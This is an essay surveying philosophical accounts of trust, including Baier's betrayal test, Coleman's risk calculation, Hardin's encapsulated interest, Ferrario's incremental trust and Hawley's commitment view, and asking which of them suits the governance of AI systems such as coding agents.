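# Philosophical accounts of trust and the governance of AI systems

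## What is trust, and how does it differ from reliance?

Trust is the attitude one party, the trustor, takes towards another, the trustee, when leaving something that matters in the trustee's care and expecting the trustee to look after it. People trust doctors with their health, friends with their secrets and strangers to give them directions. Psychologists, sociologists and lawyers have long studied trust, but moral philosophers came to it late. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complained of "a strange silence on the topic" in the tradition she knew, and much of the later philosophical work starts from her paper. Most philosophers now hold that trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what that is.

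The disagreement now matters in practice because many public bodies and companies, including the European Commission, name "trustworthy AI" as their goal. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, audits, company rules and sanctions that decide how developers build and release AI systems and how people use them. If these rules are to aim at trustworthiness, the people who write them need to know what the word commits them to requiring, what evidence they should accept, and whom they should hold responsible when something goes wrong. Philosophical accounts of trust are an obvious source of guidance, though philosophers mostly developed them with friends, doctors and shopkeepers in mind.

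### A trusts B to do X

Philosophers usually treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. The third part matters because we rarely trust someone in every respect. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of trusting your neighbour to water a plant while you are on holiday but not to look after your daughter.

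Some philosophers think the two-part form, "A trusts B", is more basic than the three-part form, "A trusts B to do X". Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, since nobody analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her *for* some third thing. These objections to the three-part form have some force for families and friendships, but much less for a tax adviser or diagnostic software. Calling either "trustworthy" without naming a task is too vague for anyone to check, because software that reads X-rays well, for example, may be bad at recommending a dose.

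B can also fail by overstepping the limits of what B is trusted with. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. Trustees normally have some discretion over how to look after what the trustor has left with them, and Baier thinks that normal people pick up the cues that show where that discretion ends. The example is relevant to any loosely described job that one party hands to another.

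According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, A can trust B to do X only if A is vulnerable to B, relies on B to be competent at X, and relies on B to be willing to do it. The competence condition is the least controversial, since nobody trusts a surgeon they believe cannot operate. Philosophers disagree about whether B's willingness can come from any motive or only from certain ones.

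Baier initially defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". If the trustor removes the vulnerability, trust seems to disappear too. Suppose A trusts B to drive the car straight home after work, but then secretly follows B the whole way to check. A no longer seems to trust B. Monitoring, which means spending time or resources to check what a trustee is doing or has done, therefore seems to undermine trust beyond some threshold. Not every precaution has this effect. Parents who lend a teenager the car for a summer job can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager. But nobody has specified the threshold, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that doing so is difficult. This is a problem for anyone who wants governance to rest on trust, because much of governance consists of checking, and a regulator who inspected a company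 every week might have excellent grounds for relying on it while hardly trusting it.

### The betrayal test

Holton defines relying on something as planning on the supposition that it will happen. A person can therefore rely on an event while doubting that it will occur. People rely in this sense on chairs, the weather and alarm clocks, and also on people they do not trust. Baier gives the example of a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there, and they may count on a newly hired guard to frighten off the poisoner, but their trust is gone. She adds that comedians and blackmailers also depend on other people's reactions, which we would not call trust.

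Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus what Katherine Hawley calls "some extra factor". But Joshua Kelsall (2024) defends an account on which trust is not a form of reliance.

Baier's betrayal test detects the extra factor that separates trust from mere reliance. If someone trusted, a failure can betray them or let them down, not only disappoint them. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had only relied on him. When a friend reveals a secret after swearing to keep it, however, Durán and Pozzi (2025) point out in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* that it is appropriate to feel betrayed and to demand an explanation or an apology. It makes no sense to demand an apology from a light bulb that fails.

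The test depends on which reaction would be *fitting*, not on which reaction people actually have. People can react in ways that aren't fitting, as when drivers curse a car that won't start. If users of a chatbot reported feeling betrayed by it, their reports would be evidence about the users, but would not by themselves show that betrayal was a fitting thing to feel toward a chatbot.

Many writers who cite Baier's phrase "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" omit "or at least let down", which makes her test stricter. Rowland Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, objects that many breaches of trust are not betrayals. A goalkeeper trusts a defender to stop the ball at the near post, and the defender misses it. A stranger, asked for the time, gives the wrong answer. An author promises a journal editor a paper by a certain date and doesn't deliver it. In each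 case someone has let someone else down, but "betrayal" is too strong a word. If the author writes the paper and sends it to a rival journal, the editor may well feel betrayed, because, Stout explains, this joint undertaking needed loyalty to succeed. Betrayal is confined to undertakings of that kind, but trust extends much further and includes the trust people place in experts.

Stout's cases are persuasive, and they count against the argument that nobody can trust a machine because machines cannot betray anyone. If trust required the possibility of betrayal in the full sense, the goalkeeper could not trust the defender either. The milder version of the test allows the goalkeeper's trust and still excludes the alarm clock, because B can let A down only if there was something B *ought* to have done. Philosophers call expectations about what someone ought to do normative, as opposed to predictions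 about what they will do. Kant's neighbours predicted that he would walk past but did not think he owed it to them.

Even in its milder form, though, the test is more a way to recognize trust than a definition of it. It doesn't explain why a sense of betrayal fits some failures and not others. If a trustee fails purely by accident, for instance, feeling betrayed seems out of place even though the trust was real. Any account of trust has to explain this difference.

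### Trusting someone who may well fail

Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car even though they believe the teenager may well abuse their trust. They hope that being trusted will, over time, make the teenager more responsible. This practice is usually called therapeutic trust, and the example comes from the philosopher Victoria McGeer.

Therapeutic trust is a hard case for two reasons. First, many philosophers hold that trusting someone to do something involves believing that they will do it, and these parents have no such belief. Second, it doesn't fit the betrayal test well. Parents who half expected a dent in the door will probably be disappointed to find one, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the case as a possible exception and moves on to more usual forms of trust.

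Stout instead separates the attitude of trust from trusting behaviour. A climber with nothing else to hold may grab a partner's hand while doubting the partner's grip, and so act trustingly without having the attitude of trust. On this reading, the parents do the same with the car. Stout uses the distinction to explain how Judas could betray Jesus even though Jesus knew what was coming. Jesus kept Judas among the apostles, and in that sense went on trusting him. A person can therefore be betrayed even when they expect it.

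This treatment is neater than calling the case an exception, but it makes trust harder to measure. If people's behaviour can differ from their attitude, then observing what they hand over to someone or something does not reveal whether they trust it. The climber, for example, hands over everything. Therapeutic trust also presupposes a trustee who, like a teenager and unlike an alarm clock, can notice the trust and become more responsible because of it.

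### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is the property of the trustee that makes trust well placed. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. Conversely, Miranda Fricker's work on epistemic injustice describes listeners who, out of prejudice about a speaker's race or gender, refuse to believe someone who deserves belief.

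Trust is *justified* when the trustor has good reasons for it, such as good evidence, and *well-grounded* when the trustee is in fact trustworthy. A patient who meets a practising psychiatrist in a clinic arguably has decent reasons to trust her. The trust of Alemi's patients may therefore have been justified, but it was misplaced rather than well-grounded, because she was not trustworthy in the relevant respect. Correcting this required someone to investigate Alemi, however sensible her patients were.

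Making people trust AI more is therefore a separate project from making AI more trustworthy. An advertising campaign could increase people's trust without making the systems any more trustworthy. Writers on AI policy still disagree about where trust belongs. Alexa Alice Joubin, who co-wrote *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), argues that it lies in social connections and is not a simple property of a machine. This is correct for trust as most philosophers use the word. Trustworthiness, however, is a property, and whether a machine can have it depends on what trustworthiness requires.

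### Three families of account and four tests

Engineers define reliability roughly as the probability that a thing will perform its function under stated conditions for a stated time. In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?*, Nickel, Franssen and Kroes (2010) sorted accounts of trust by how far they depart from that notion. Pure rational-choice accounts, which draw on work by James Coleman, Diego Gambetta and Russell Hardin, treat trust as a judgment that relying on the trustee is worth the risk, which does not differ in principle from a judgment of reliability. Motivation-attributing accounts add that the trustor ascribes a particular kind of motive to the trustee, such as goodwill. A third group replaces motive with what the trustor is entitled to expect of the trustee, such as keeping a commitment.

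Nickel and colleagues concluded that the motivation-attributing notion of trust does not apply straightforwardly to intelligent systems, or to large systems made up of people and technology. That does not make the notion false, since an account of trust may describe friendship accurately and still be of no use to an inspector. An account that is useful to inspectors could also miss most of what people value in trusting one another. Four questions can test whether an account is suited to the specific task of grounding AI governance.

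1. Does the account apply to the thing governed? Rules may cover an AI model, a product built on the model, or the company that sells it. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", and she counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. On her view a company qualifies without much trouble. A model qualifies only if it is an agent with something like a will, and that needs an argument.

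2. Can outsiders check its conditions? An old friend may know a person's motives from years of acquaintance. Inspectors and auditors have documents, tests and interviews. Alemi's patients could not easily discover that she had no degree, but a licensing body could have asked the medical school. Had trustworthiness consisted entirely in the warmth of her feelings towards patients, the licensing body would have had far less to go on.

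3. Does it name who answers for failure? When a friend gives away a secret, it is obvious who owes the apology. When an AI system gives a patient bad advice, the candidates include the developer, the hospital and the doctor who passed the advice on. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns that loose talk of trustworthy AI may assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it. A usable account has to point to a person or an organisation that can explain the failure and put it right.

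4. Does it show when trust is misplaced, including after a system changes? A doctor's competence tends to grow or fade over years. A developer can replace the model behind a product overnight and keep the product's name, so that test results from March describe a system that nobody is using in April. An account that can guide governance has to indicate which changes cancel the old grounds for trust and which ones leave them standing.

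## Is trust only a calculation of risk?

Rational-choice accounts reduce trust to a judgment about risk, in which the trustee's motives matter only as evidence of what the trustee will do. Sociologists and economists developed most of these accounts to explain why people lend to, hire and make deals with one another without being sure of the outcome.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave a much-cited definition of trust in *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations*, a collection he edited in 1988. He defines it as "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another to perform some action (quoted in Ferrario, 2025, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). He adds that the trustor must form this expectation before being able to monitor the action, and that the action must affect what the trustor does. A homeowner who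 watches a bricklayer all day is not trusting her in this sense. Because the probability is subjective, it can be high even when the trustee is untrustworthy, as it presumably was for Zholia Alemi's patients.

In *Trust as a Commodity*, a chapter in the same collection, the economist Partha Dasgupta observes that economists usually take trust for granted although it is central to all transactions. He too thinks trust matters most before people can monitor one another. Dasgupta (2012) later asks when people who have agreed on a joint plan can be confident that they will keep their promises. That question is about their situation as much as their state of mind, since the same promise may be credible only in some settings.

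### Coleman's bet

James Coleman, also a sociologist, turned the idea into a rule for deciding whether to trust someone. *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (Coleman, 1982) gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager of the bank's Norwegian department had arranged the payment through a bank in Amsterdam, without a contract or any paperwork.

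The manager had put the bank's money at the shipowner's disposal. If the shipowner proved trustworthy, Hambros would be better off than if it had refused, and if not, it would be worse off. Coleman concludes that a potential trustor weighs exactly what a rational person weighs before placing a bet: the chance of winning, the amount to be won and the amount to be lost. Let *p* be the chance that the trustee performs, *G* the trustor's gain if so, and *L* the loss if not. Trusting has a positive expected value when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which gives Coleman's condition:

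*p*/(1 − *p*) > *L*/*G*

This is the same as requiring *p* to exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). It assumes that the trustor neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake.

The Hambros manager knew *L* exactly. *G* was vaguer, because it consisted of future business from the shipowner. If he valued that business at £2,000, he needed odds of better than 100 to 1 that the shipowner would repay. Coleman thinks *p* is often the hardest of the three to know, which is why merchant bankers put so much effort into gathering information. This information is useful because it moves the estimate of *p* well above or below the point at which the decision would change.

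Now suppose a programmer can hand a task to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own. If the agent performs, she saves 2 hours. If it fails, she loses 40 hours finding the fault and repairing the damage. *L*/*G* is 20, so she needs odds of better than 20 to 1, and *p* must exceed 40/42, or about 95%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time sounds useful, but it would cost her 2.2 hours per task on average. One that succeeds 97% of the time would save her about 44 minutes. The threshold rises with the cost of failure:

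| Cost of a failure | Odds needed | *p* must exceed | Failures she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% | fewer than 1 in 2 |
| 10 hours | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | fewer than 1 in 6 |
| 40 hours | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | fewer than 1 in 21 |
| 200 hours | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | fewer than 1 in 101 |
| 2,000 hours | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | fewer than 1 in 1,001 |

Establishing a success rate of 99.9% takes far more testing than establishing one of 95.2%. If the test tasks are independent of one another and resemble the real ones, about 60 successes in a row are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 21, but it takes about 3,000 for 1 in 1,001. Outsiders can therefore check the condition in principle, but checking is hardest for the tasks where failure would be worst.

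Suppose the programmer estimates the agent's *p* at 97%. On Coleman's definition, she trusts it with a job where she would lose 40 hours if it failed, but not with one where she would lose 200. On Gambetta's definition, she trusts it equally with both jobs, because her estimate of *p* is the same. Coleman's definition suits governance better, because people need to know how much they would lose from a failure, as well as how often a system succeeds, to decide whether to use it.

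However, this condition counts only the trustor's own gains and losses. If the agent's mistake also exposes customers' data, a loss to them equivalent to another 400 hours, then *p* ought to exceed 440/442, or 99.5%. A programmer who counts just her own time will require *p* to exceed only 95.2%. A regulator may therefore have good reason to forbid a decision that is rational for her.

### When the trustor can check

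In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, the economist Harvey James (2001) identifies two gaps in Coleman's model. A trustor who decides against trusting in the model walks away, whereas real people can take out insurance, go to court or monitor the person they are relying on. Coleman also takes *p* as given and does not explain where it comes from.

In James's own model an employer either leaves a worker alone, which James calls trusting, or pays to monitor the worker. Suppose the worker has promised effort *a*\* and is tempted to supply a lower effort *a*. Let *V* be the unpleasantness of effort and *H* the worker's honesty, measured as the discomfort of breaking the promise by one unit of effort. An unmonitored worker keeps the promise if *H* is at least

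(*V*(*a*\*) − *V*(*a*)) / (*a*\* − *a*).

If the employer catches shirkers with probability *q* and dismisses them without their wage *w*, the numerator falls by *qw*. Less honest workers will then keep the promise too, so monitoring raises *p*. But according to James, performing under monitoring does not show that a worker is trustworthy, because the employer never trusted the worker.

A coding agent has no wage to lose, but the programmer can still benefit from checking its work, because she can catch faults before they do damage. Suppose a review takes half an hour and finds every serious fault. Skipping the review then makes sense only if the expected damage, 40(1 − *p*) hours, is less than half an hour, which requires *p* to be above 98.75%. If *p* is between 25% and 98.75%, she does best to use the agent and check its work. Coleman's threshold of 95.2% was too low because it compared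 unchecked use with not using the agent at all. A rational user will therefore rely on a wide range of systems without trusting them in James's sense.

People also learn what *p* is by checking. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that some organisations base what they call trust on continually measuring outcomes and feeding the results back. One respondent found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruptions, where results come back within seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where they take weeks. Coleman's account would predict this, since quick feedback soon gives a good estimate of *p*. But these organisations use "trust" for checking, which James treats as the alternative to trust.

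### Hardin's encapsulated interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin offered a reason why the trustee would honor the trust, which Gambetta's definition and Coleman's condition both leave out. On his encapsulated-interest account, A trusts B when A has grounds to expect that B will treat A's interests as partly B's own. B may do so to maintain a relationship with A, as a shopkeeper does with a regular customer. B may also do so out of affection, as a friend or relative does, or to protect a reputation, as a seller does who knows that future customers will read the reviews.

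Hardin's account is hard to classify. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes grouped him with the rational-choice theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as holding that only the probability that the trustee will be motivated matters, but then discusses his theory in detail among those that require a particular motive. Ferrario also lists him under both headings. The theory fits partly under each. On Hardin's account, when A trusts B, A believes something about B's motive, so a person who merely knew that B performs 97% of the time would not count as trusting B. But that motive can be plain self-interest, and A cares about it because it makes B more likely to perform.

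The requirement makes Hardin's notion of trust much narrower than Coleman's. Hardin accepted that much cooperation takes place with little or no trust. In *Internet Capital*, Hardin (2004) argues that relationships on the internet are typically too thin to support trust between people who do not also have fairly rich relationships offline. He thinks the internet works best for things that people can readily check. The same doubt applies to a software company with millions of users, which would not notice losing its relationship with a typical user. The most likely reason for such a company to look after its users is concern for its reputation, which protects them only against failures that become widely known.

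The Stanford Encyclopedia presents a counterexample to Hardin's account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them, and he wants to keep them so that he can daydream about having sex with them. On Hardin's account he is trustworthy, because he has an interest in continuing the relationship and has taken on enough of the women's interests to do so. But the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why he employed them.

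Hardin's defenders could reply that trust has three parts: the person who trusts, the person trusted, and what that person is trusted to do. The employer may then be trustworthy about pay and working hours but not about respecting the women, since he ignores their interest in not being objectified. This reply seems right, and it makes the account more useful to an inspector, who could ask which of the users' interests a company has reason to protect and which it can safely ignore. But it doesn't remove the objection. If the women found out why he treated them well, many of them would think they had been wrong to trust him even about their pay, although he had always paid them on time. Their complaint would be about his reasons, and it could be justified even if he were perfectly reliable.

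### Losing a bet and being wronged

The employer's case illustrates a general objection to accounts like Gambetta's, which Karen Jones calls "risk-assessment views". Critics say these views do not try to separate trust from mere reliance. If *p*, *G* and *L* are the same, the programmer's calculation is the same whether she gives her task to a coding agent or a human contractor. Yet if the contractor takes her money and does nothing, she can blame him and demand an explanation.

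One of Coleman's own examples shows what a calculation of risk leaves out. A lonely schoolgirl lets a boy she hardly knows walk her home through a wood, and he sexually assaults her. Coleman analyses her decision as he analyses the banker's. On his account, she stood to gain a boyfriend's attention and risked a loss whose size she could not know. He remarks, correctly, that trust is sometimes misplaced, but the boy also wronged her, and no value of *p*, *G* or *L* can represent that wrong.

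A rational-choice theorist might add the pain of betrayal to *L*. James describes a similar model by Snijders and Keren, which includes the trustor's regret at having misplaced trust and the trustee's guilt at having exploited it. Such additions may well improve predictions of who will trust whom, but they do not explain betrayal. The theorist still needs another theory to explain why a friend's failure hurts in a way that a light bulb's does not.

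In *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, Philip Nickel (2017) argues that social explanation does not need to distinguish reliance based on a belief in someone's goodwill from reliance on their other motives. Developing a suggestion of Hardin's, he holds that a concept of trust should pick out something that arises from people's central concerns and interests and helps to explain how cooperative practices and institutions begin and survive. Nickel imagines that Francesca can give George $20, which he can turn into $80 and is free to keep. She hands over the money because she believes that George regards her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him. But if George pays her back, the two may go on cooperating, and if he doesn't, she may press for rules and penalties to restrain people like him. Either result would be just as likely if she had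 believed in his goodwill. Nickel infers that accounts of trust that exclude her make a distinction that does not help to explain these results.

His historical case is the French explorer La Salle's arrival at a settlement of the Illinois people in North America. La Salle's men landed holding their guns but did not fire. Two Illinois chiefs came forward with a calumet, a ceremonial pipe that signals peace, La Salle displayed another, and soon the Illinois were feeding their visitors. Philosophers who think trust requires belief in the other side's goodwill face a dilemma. If they deny that there was any trust, they can't use trust to explain any cooperation that followed. If they say there was trust, they must claim that the two sides believed in each other's goodwill, which is implausible and would have been irrational on so little evidence.

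The argument gives social scientists a good reason to use a broad concept, but it does less to answer the complaint about blame. Nickel himself says that his constraint is neutral about other aims, such as explaining why trust is linked to certain moral attitudes. The broad concept also has a drawback, because Nickel counts a sheer lack of better options among the strategic reasons that can dispose people to trust. Baier's customers kept using the shop with the poisoned food for that reason, but they did not trust it. The Illinois, with armed strangers in the middle of their camp, may not have had much more choice. A regulator who adopted the broad concept would have to treat heavy use of an unavoidable product as a sign of trust.

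Coleman's account is useful to a regulator who wants to know who will bear the losses. He describes three roles for an intermediary between trustor and trustee. An entrepreneur, such as an investment bank, pools the resources of several trustors and places them with others who are expected to earn a return. An adviser only recommends the trustee, and loses only credibility if the advice is bad. A guarantor promises to cover the loss. The Amsterdam bank paid the shipyard because Hambros would have to repay it even if the shipowner defaulted. An auditor who certifies an AI product acts as an adviser, and a vendor or insurer who undertakes to compensate users acts as a guarantor. A guarantee settles who pays for a failure, which is often what an injured user most needs to know, but not who was at fault. A company could also treat the payments as an ordinary cost of doing business.

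### Trusting a machine by not checking it

AI systems fit the rational-choice account easily, since anyone can estimate *p*, *G* and *L* for a coding agent without asking whether it has motives. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI meets only this account, and concluded that people rely on AI but do not trust it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues defend the notion of trustworthy AI in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), but they too want more than probabilities. They think that a purely epistemic account, based only on the trustor's beliefs and evidence, can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable.

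A group of researchers in Zurich looked for the difference in monitoring. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, define "control" as gathering or processing further information about how reliable a trustee is. They then build up trust in layers:

- X *simply trusts* Y when X is willing to rely on Y to do something for a certain goal, and plans to do so without further control. X need not have any belief about Y.
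- Y is *trustworthy* when Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to rely on Y without control.
- X *reflectively trusts* Y when X believes that Y is trustworthy.
- X has *paradigmatic trust* in Y when X trusts Y both simply and reflectively.

Simple trust can occur by itself. Small children have it in their parents, and tourists have it in a stranger whose hand gestures they follow to a hotel. Reflective trust can also occur by itself. Two colleagues from countries that have fought a war may each have good evidence that the other is trustworthy, but be unable to stop checking up on each other. One person can also have different kinds of trust in the same machine. Ferrario and colleagues describe Diana, a data scientist who helped to build an AI system for a client. She has paradigmatic trust in its predictions because she understands how it works, but only simple trust in its ability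 to advance the client's business goals because she knows too little about the business to judge.

Most users know less than Diana. According to Ferrario and colleagues, the most common practical reason people have for trusting AI is the effort needed to check it, since an ordinary user would have to study computer science and applied mathematics to assess the system properly. That is a reason to stop checking, but it is not evidence that the system is good. In the programmer's case, if a review took an hour and a half instead of half an hour, skipping it would become rational once *p* passed 96.25%, although the agent would be no better than before. A sensible user therefore gives up sooner on inspecting a system that is harder to inspect. When that happens, someone with more time and expertise than the user needs to do the checking.

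The model also implies that trust should be reassessed when a system changes. Developers retrain many AI systems on new data, so the same customer may get a different result next month. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that no program that learns can be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless someone controls the learning sufficiently. A programmer who stopped reviewing an agent's code because of its record loses at least part of her reason for doing so when the developer replaces the agent's model, and she should resume reviewing until she has a new estimate of *p*.

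One objection is that simple trust seems no different from mere reliance, since people also rely on things without monitoring them. Few people test a chair before sitting down or stay awake to make sure their alarm clock rings. The same objection applies to paradigmatic trust. Someone whose clock has worked every morning for ten years correctly believes that it has properties that justify relying on it without checking, so by the definitions above, that person has paradigmatic trust in the clock.

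Ferrario and colleagues cannot avoid this problem by defining trust as forgoing checks one could have made, perhaps out of respect for the trustee. That definition would exclude people who have no means of checking, such as the child and the tourist, who are among their examples of simple trust. It would also still include the owner of the clock, who could have set a second one.

Ferrario has since accepted most of the objection. His 2025 paper treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, and no longer as a separate relation that requires something beyond reliance. Trust increases as the trustor puts less effort into monitoring, becomes more confident in a good result or expects a larger gain. Ferrario imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob makes the right decisions about when to follow it, but he consults the documentation,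 interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues decide equally well with far less effort, so they trust the system more than he does. Even if the hospital requires a fixed set of checks, Bob's trust can still grow as he becomes more confident.

This version lets researchers measure how much effort people put into checking a system, and compare it with how often they follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. It also eases the worry that inspection destroys trust, since a regulator can inspect a company every week and become steadily more confident in it. But it loses the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier's test was meant to capture. Kant's neighbours did not monitor him and were very confident that he would walk past on time. On Ferrario's measure they trusted him a great deal, although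 he would not have wronged them by staying at home.

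## Which motives or commitments turn reliance into trust?

A measure like Ferrario's records how much people check a trustee and how confident they are, but it leaves out why the trustee behaves well. Suppose a doctor gives a patient excellent care only because she is afraid he will sue her. Coleman would advise the patient to trust her if the chance of good care is high enough, and her fear may well make it high. Yet many people would hesitate to call her trustworthy.

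Philosophers disagree about whether that hesitation is right. Some think the doctor lacks a motive that trust requires, such as goodwill towards the patient. Others think trust depends on what the patient is entitled to expect of her, and on some of these views she is perfectly trustworthy.

### Goodwill

According to Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us. Relying on their habits, fear, anger or motives that have nothing to do with us is not trust. Trust and other kinds of reliance often occur together. We may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoners, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed. The goodwill can be slight, since people trust even their enemies not to fire on a white flag.

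Goodwill matters because trustees have discretion, and nobody can write down in advance everything that looking after something involves. Baier imagines someone who promises to help her move house and arrives saying that he had to leave his mother, who had suddenly fallen ill, to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. Baier would accept no more promises from him because, although he kept this one, he showed no judgment about when a promise should give way.

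Fear is a poor substitute for goodwill when the trustee has discretion. Baier describes a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife and comes to believe that she is dutiful only because she fears what he would do otherwise. He no longer trusts her and merely relies on his power to harm her. Baier adds that if he has any sense, he will leave her almost no discretion, because she could use it to thwart his plans for the children or to gain power over him.

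In her 1991 Tanner lectures, Baier illustrates the difference between goodwill and dependability with a story by John Updike. A father persuades his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into the deep end of a swimming pool but fails to catch him. The father pulls him out, and the mother slaps the father's face. Harold grows up still trusting his father and distrusting his mother. She was the more dependable parent, since he could count on her to attack anyone who endangered him, as he could count on a mother cat or "a well-programmed robot". But Baier thinks trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability. Harold's father had shown him affection and misjudged what the two of them could do, and incompetence is easier to correct than ill will.

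Karen Jones developed the view in 1996. She treats trust as partly a feeling, a kind of optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in some area of life, which affects how the trustor interprets events. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts this optimism with the suspicion of someone who takes a friend's lateness as disregard for their feelings. Jones also requires the trustor to expect that the trustee will be "favorably moved by the thought" that the trustor is counting on her (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

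Jones's goodwill could consist of benevolence, honesty or conscientiousness, so trustees need not like us. She needed this broader notion to explain trust in doctors, for example. As Bennett's *Demoralising Trust* points out, patients trust their doctors to tell them how ill they are, but a doctor who cared too much about being kind might be reluctant to do so.

### Tricksters, unwelcome trust and strangers

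Richard Holton used the case of a confidence trickster to argue that relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust. The trickster tells a kind woman that he has lost his wallet, expecting her to be too decent to refuse him money. He relies on her goodwill without trusting her. Jones's second condition doesn't clearly exclude the trickster either, because he also expects the woman to be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. Zac Cogley's reply does exclude him, but only by adding the condition that to trust people we must believe they *owe* us goodwill. The trickster does not believe this about his victim.

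Unwelcome trust raises a different difficulty. If an acquaintance starts to treat you as a close friend and expects you to be available at all hours, you may well resent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that people object to being counted on, not to others' optimism about their goodwill. Jones's second condition helps explain this resentment because it makes the expectation that you will respond to being counted on part of trust itself.

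Goodwill can also be unwelcome, as with the babysitter who painted the nursery. Baier adds the case of a person who seizes her from behind in a lonely library, sincerely hoping to teach her to be more careful. Goodwill is therefore not enough unless the trustee also keeps to what the trustor has left in their care.

Trust in strangers suggests that goodwill isn't necessary. A visitor who asks a passer-by for directions need not think he has any feelings about her. Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, thinks that if the passer-by sends her into a dangerous district and someone robs her there, he has betrayed her trust whatever his motives. Baier could reply that the visitor was relying on minimal goodwill, perhaps only a lack of malice.

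Jones eventually decided that no version of the goodwill account works. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of an article she published in 2012, she argues that if goodwill means friendly feeling, it excludes many people we trust. If it also covers honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes "a meaningless catch all" for some good motive or other, possibly one not directed at the trustor. Defining trustworthiness as the absence of ill will doesn't help either. Jones writes that on a bad morning she may snarl at the whole world and still come through for some of the people counting on her.

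### Readiness to feel betrayed

Holton's own theory, from 1994, focuses on the trustor's attitude rather than the trustee's motives. People can treat one another as objects to manage or as persons who are responsible for what they do. Holton calls the second attitude the participant stance, an idea that goes back to P. F. Strawson. For Holton, to trust someone is to rely on them from that stance, which includes being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The trickster therefore relies on his victim without trusting her, since he may be annoyed if she keeps her money but could not reasonably feel betrayed.

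Critics object that a readiness to feel betrayed doesn't explain when the feeling is justified, so the theory explains accidental failures no better than Baier's test did. Katherine Hawley adds that people can take the participant stance toward someone without trusting them. Her partner could come to rely on her to cook dinner every night while regarding her as a responsible person. But if he knows that she doesn't want dinner to become a matter of trust between them, he would not be justified in feeling betrayed when she doesn't cook.

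Margaret Urban Walker argued in 2006 that we trust people when we have normative expectations of them and hold them responsible for meeting those expectations. Their motive for doing so does not matter on her account. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the motives she accepts include goodwill, "pride in one's role", an impersonal sense of obligation and "fear of penalties for poor performance".

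Walker's account still needs a way to tell reasonable expectations from unreasonable ones. A man may sincerely think that his neighbours ought to mow his lawn and feel wronged when they don't. Hawley objects that theories of this type usually fail to explain which facts make an expectation appropriate.

### Commitments

On Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Hawley has no commitment to cook every night, so her partner can rely on her cooking without trusting her to do it. The man with the overgrown lawn is in the same position.

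Hawley uses "commitment" broadly. A person can acquire one by promising, by taking a job or by letting others form expectations, and the commitment may be trivial or unwelcome. The trustee need not know that anyone trusts them or have made the commitment to the trustor. If your daughter's friend promises to bring her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it even though the friend promised you nothing. She wrote in 2014 that to be trustworthy in some respect "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive".

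Much of the case for this account comes from distrust, which is different from not relying on someone. If we don't ask a very busy colleague for help, we need not distrust her. She probably wouldn't mind finding out that we hadn't asked, but she would probably be hurt or angry to learn that we distrusted her for no good reason. Hawley thinks a theory of trust should also explain this difference, and that goodwill theories can't. These theories imply that to distrust people is to expect ill will from them, but we also distrust people who are merely careless. On Hawley's account, we distrust someone when we believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it.

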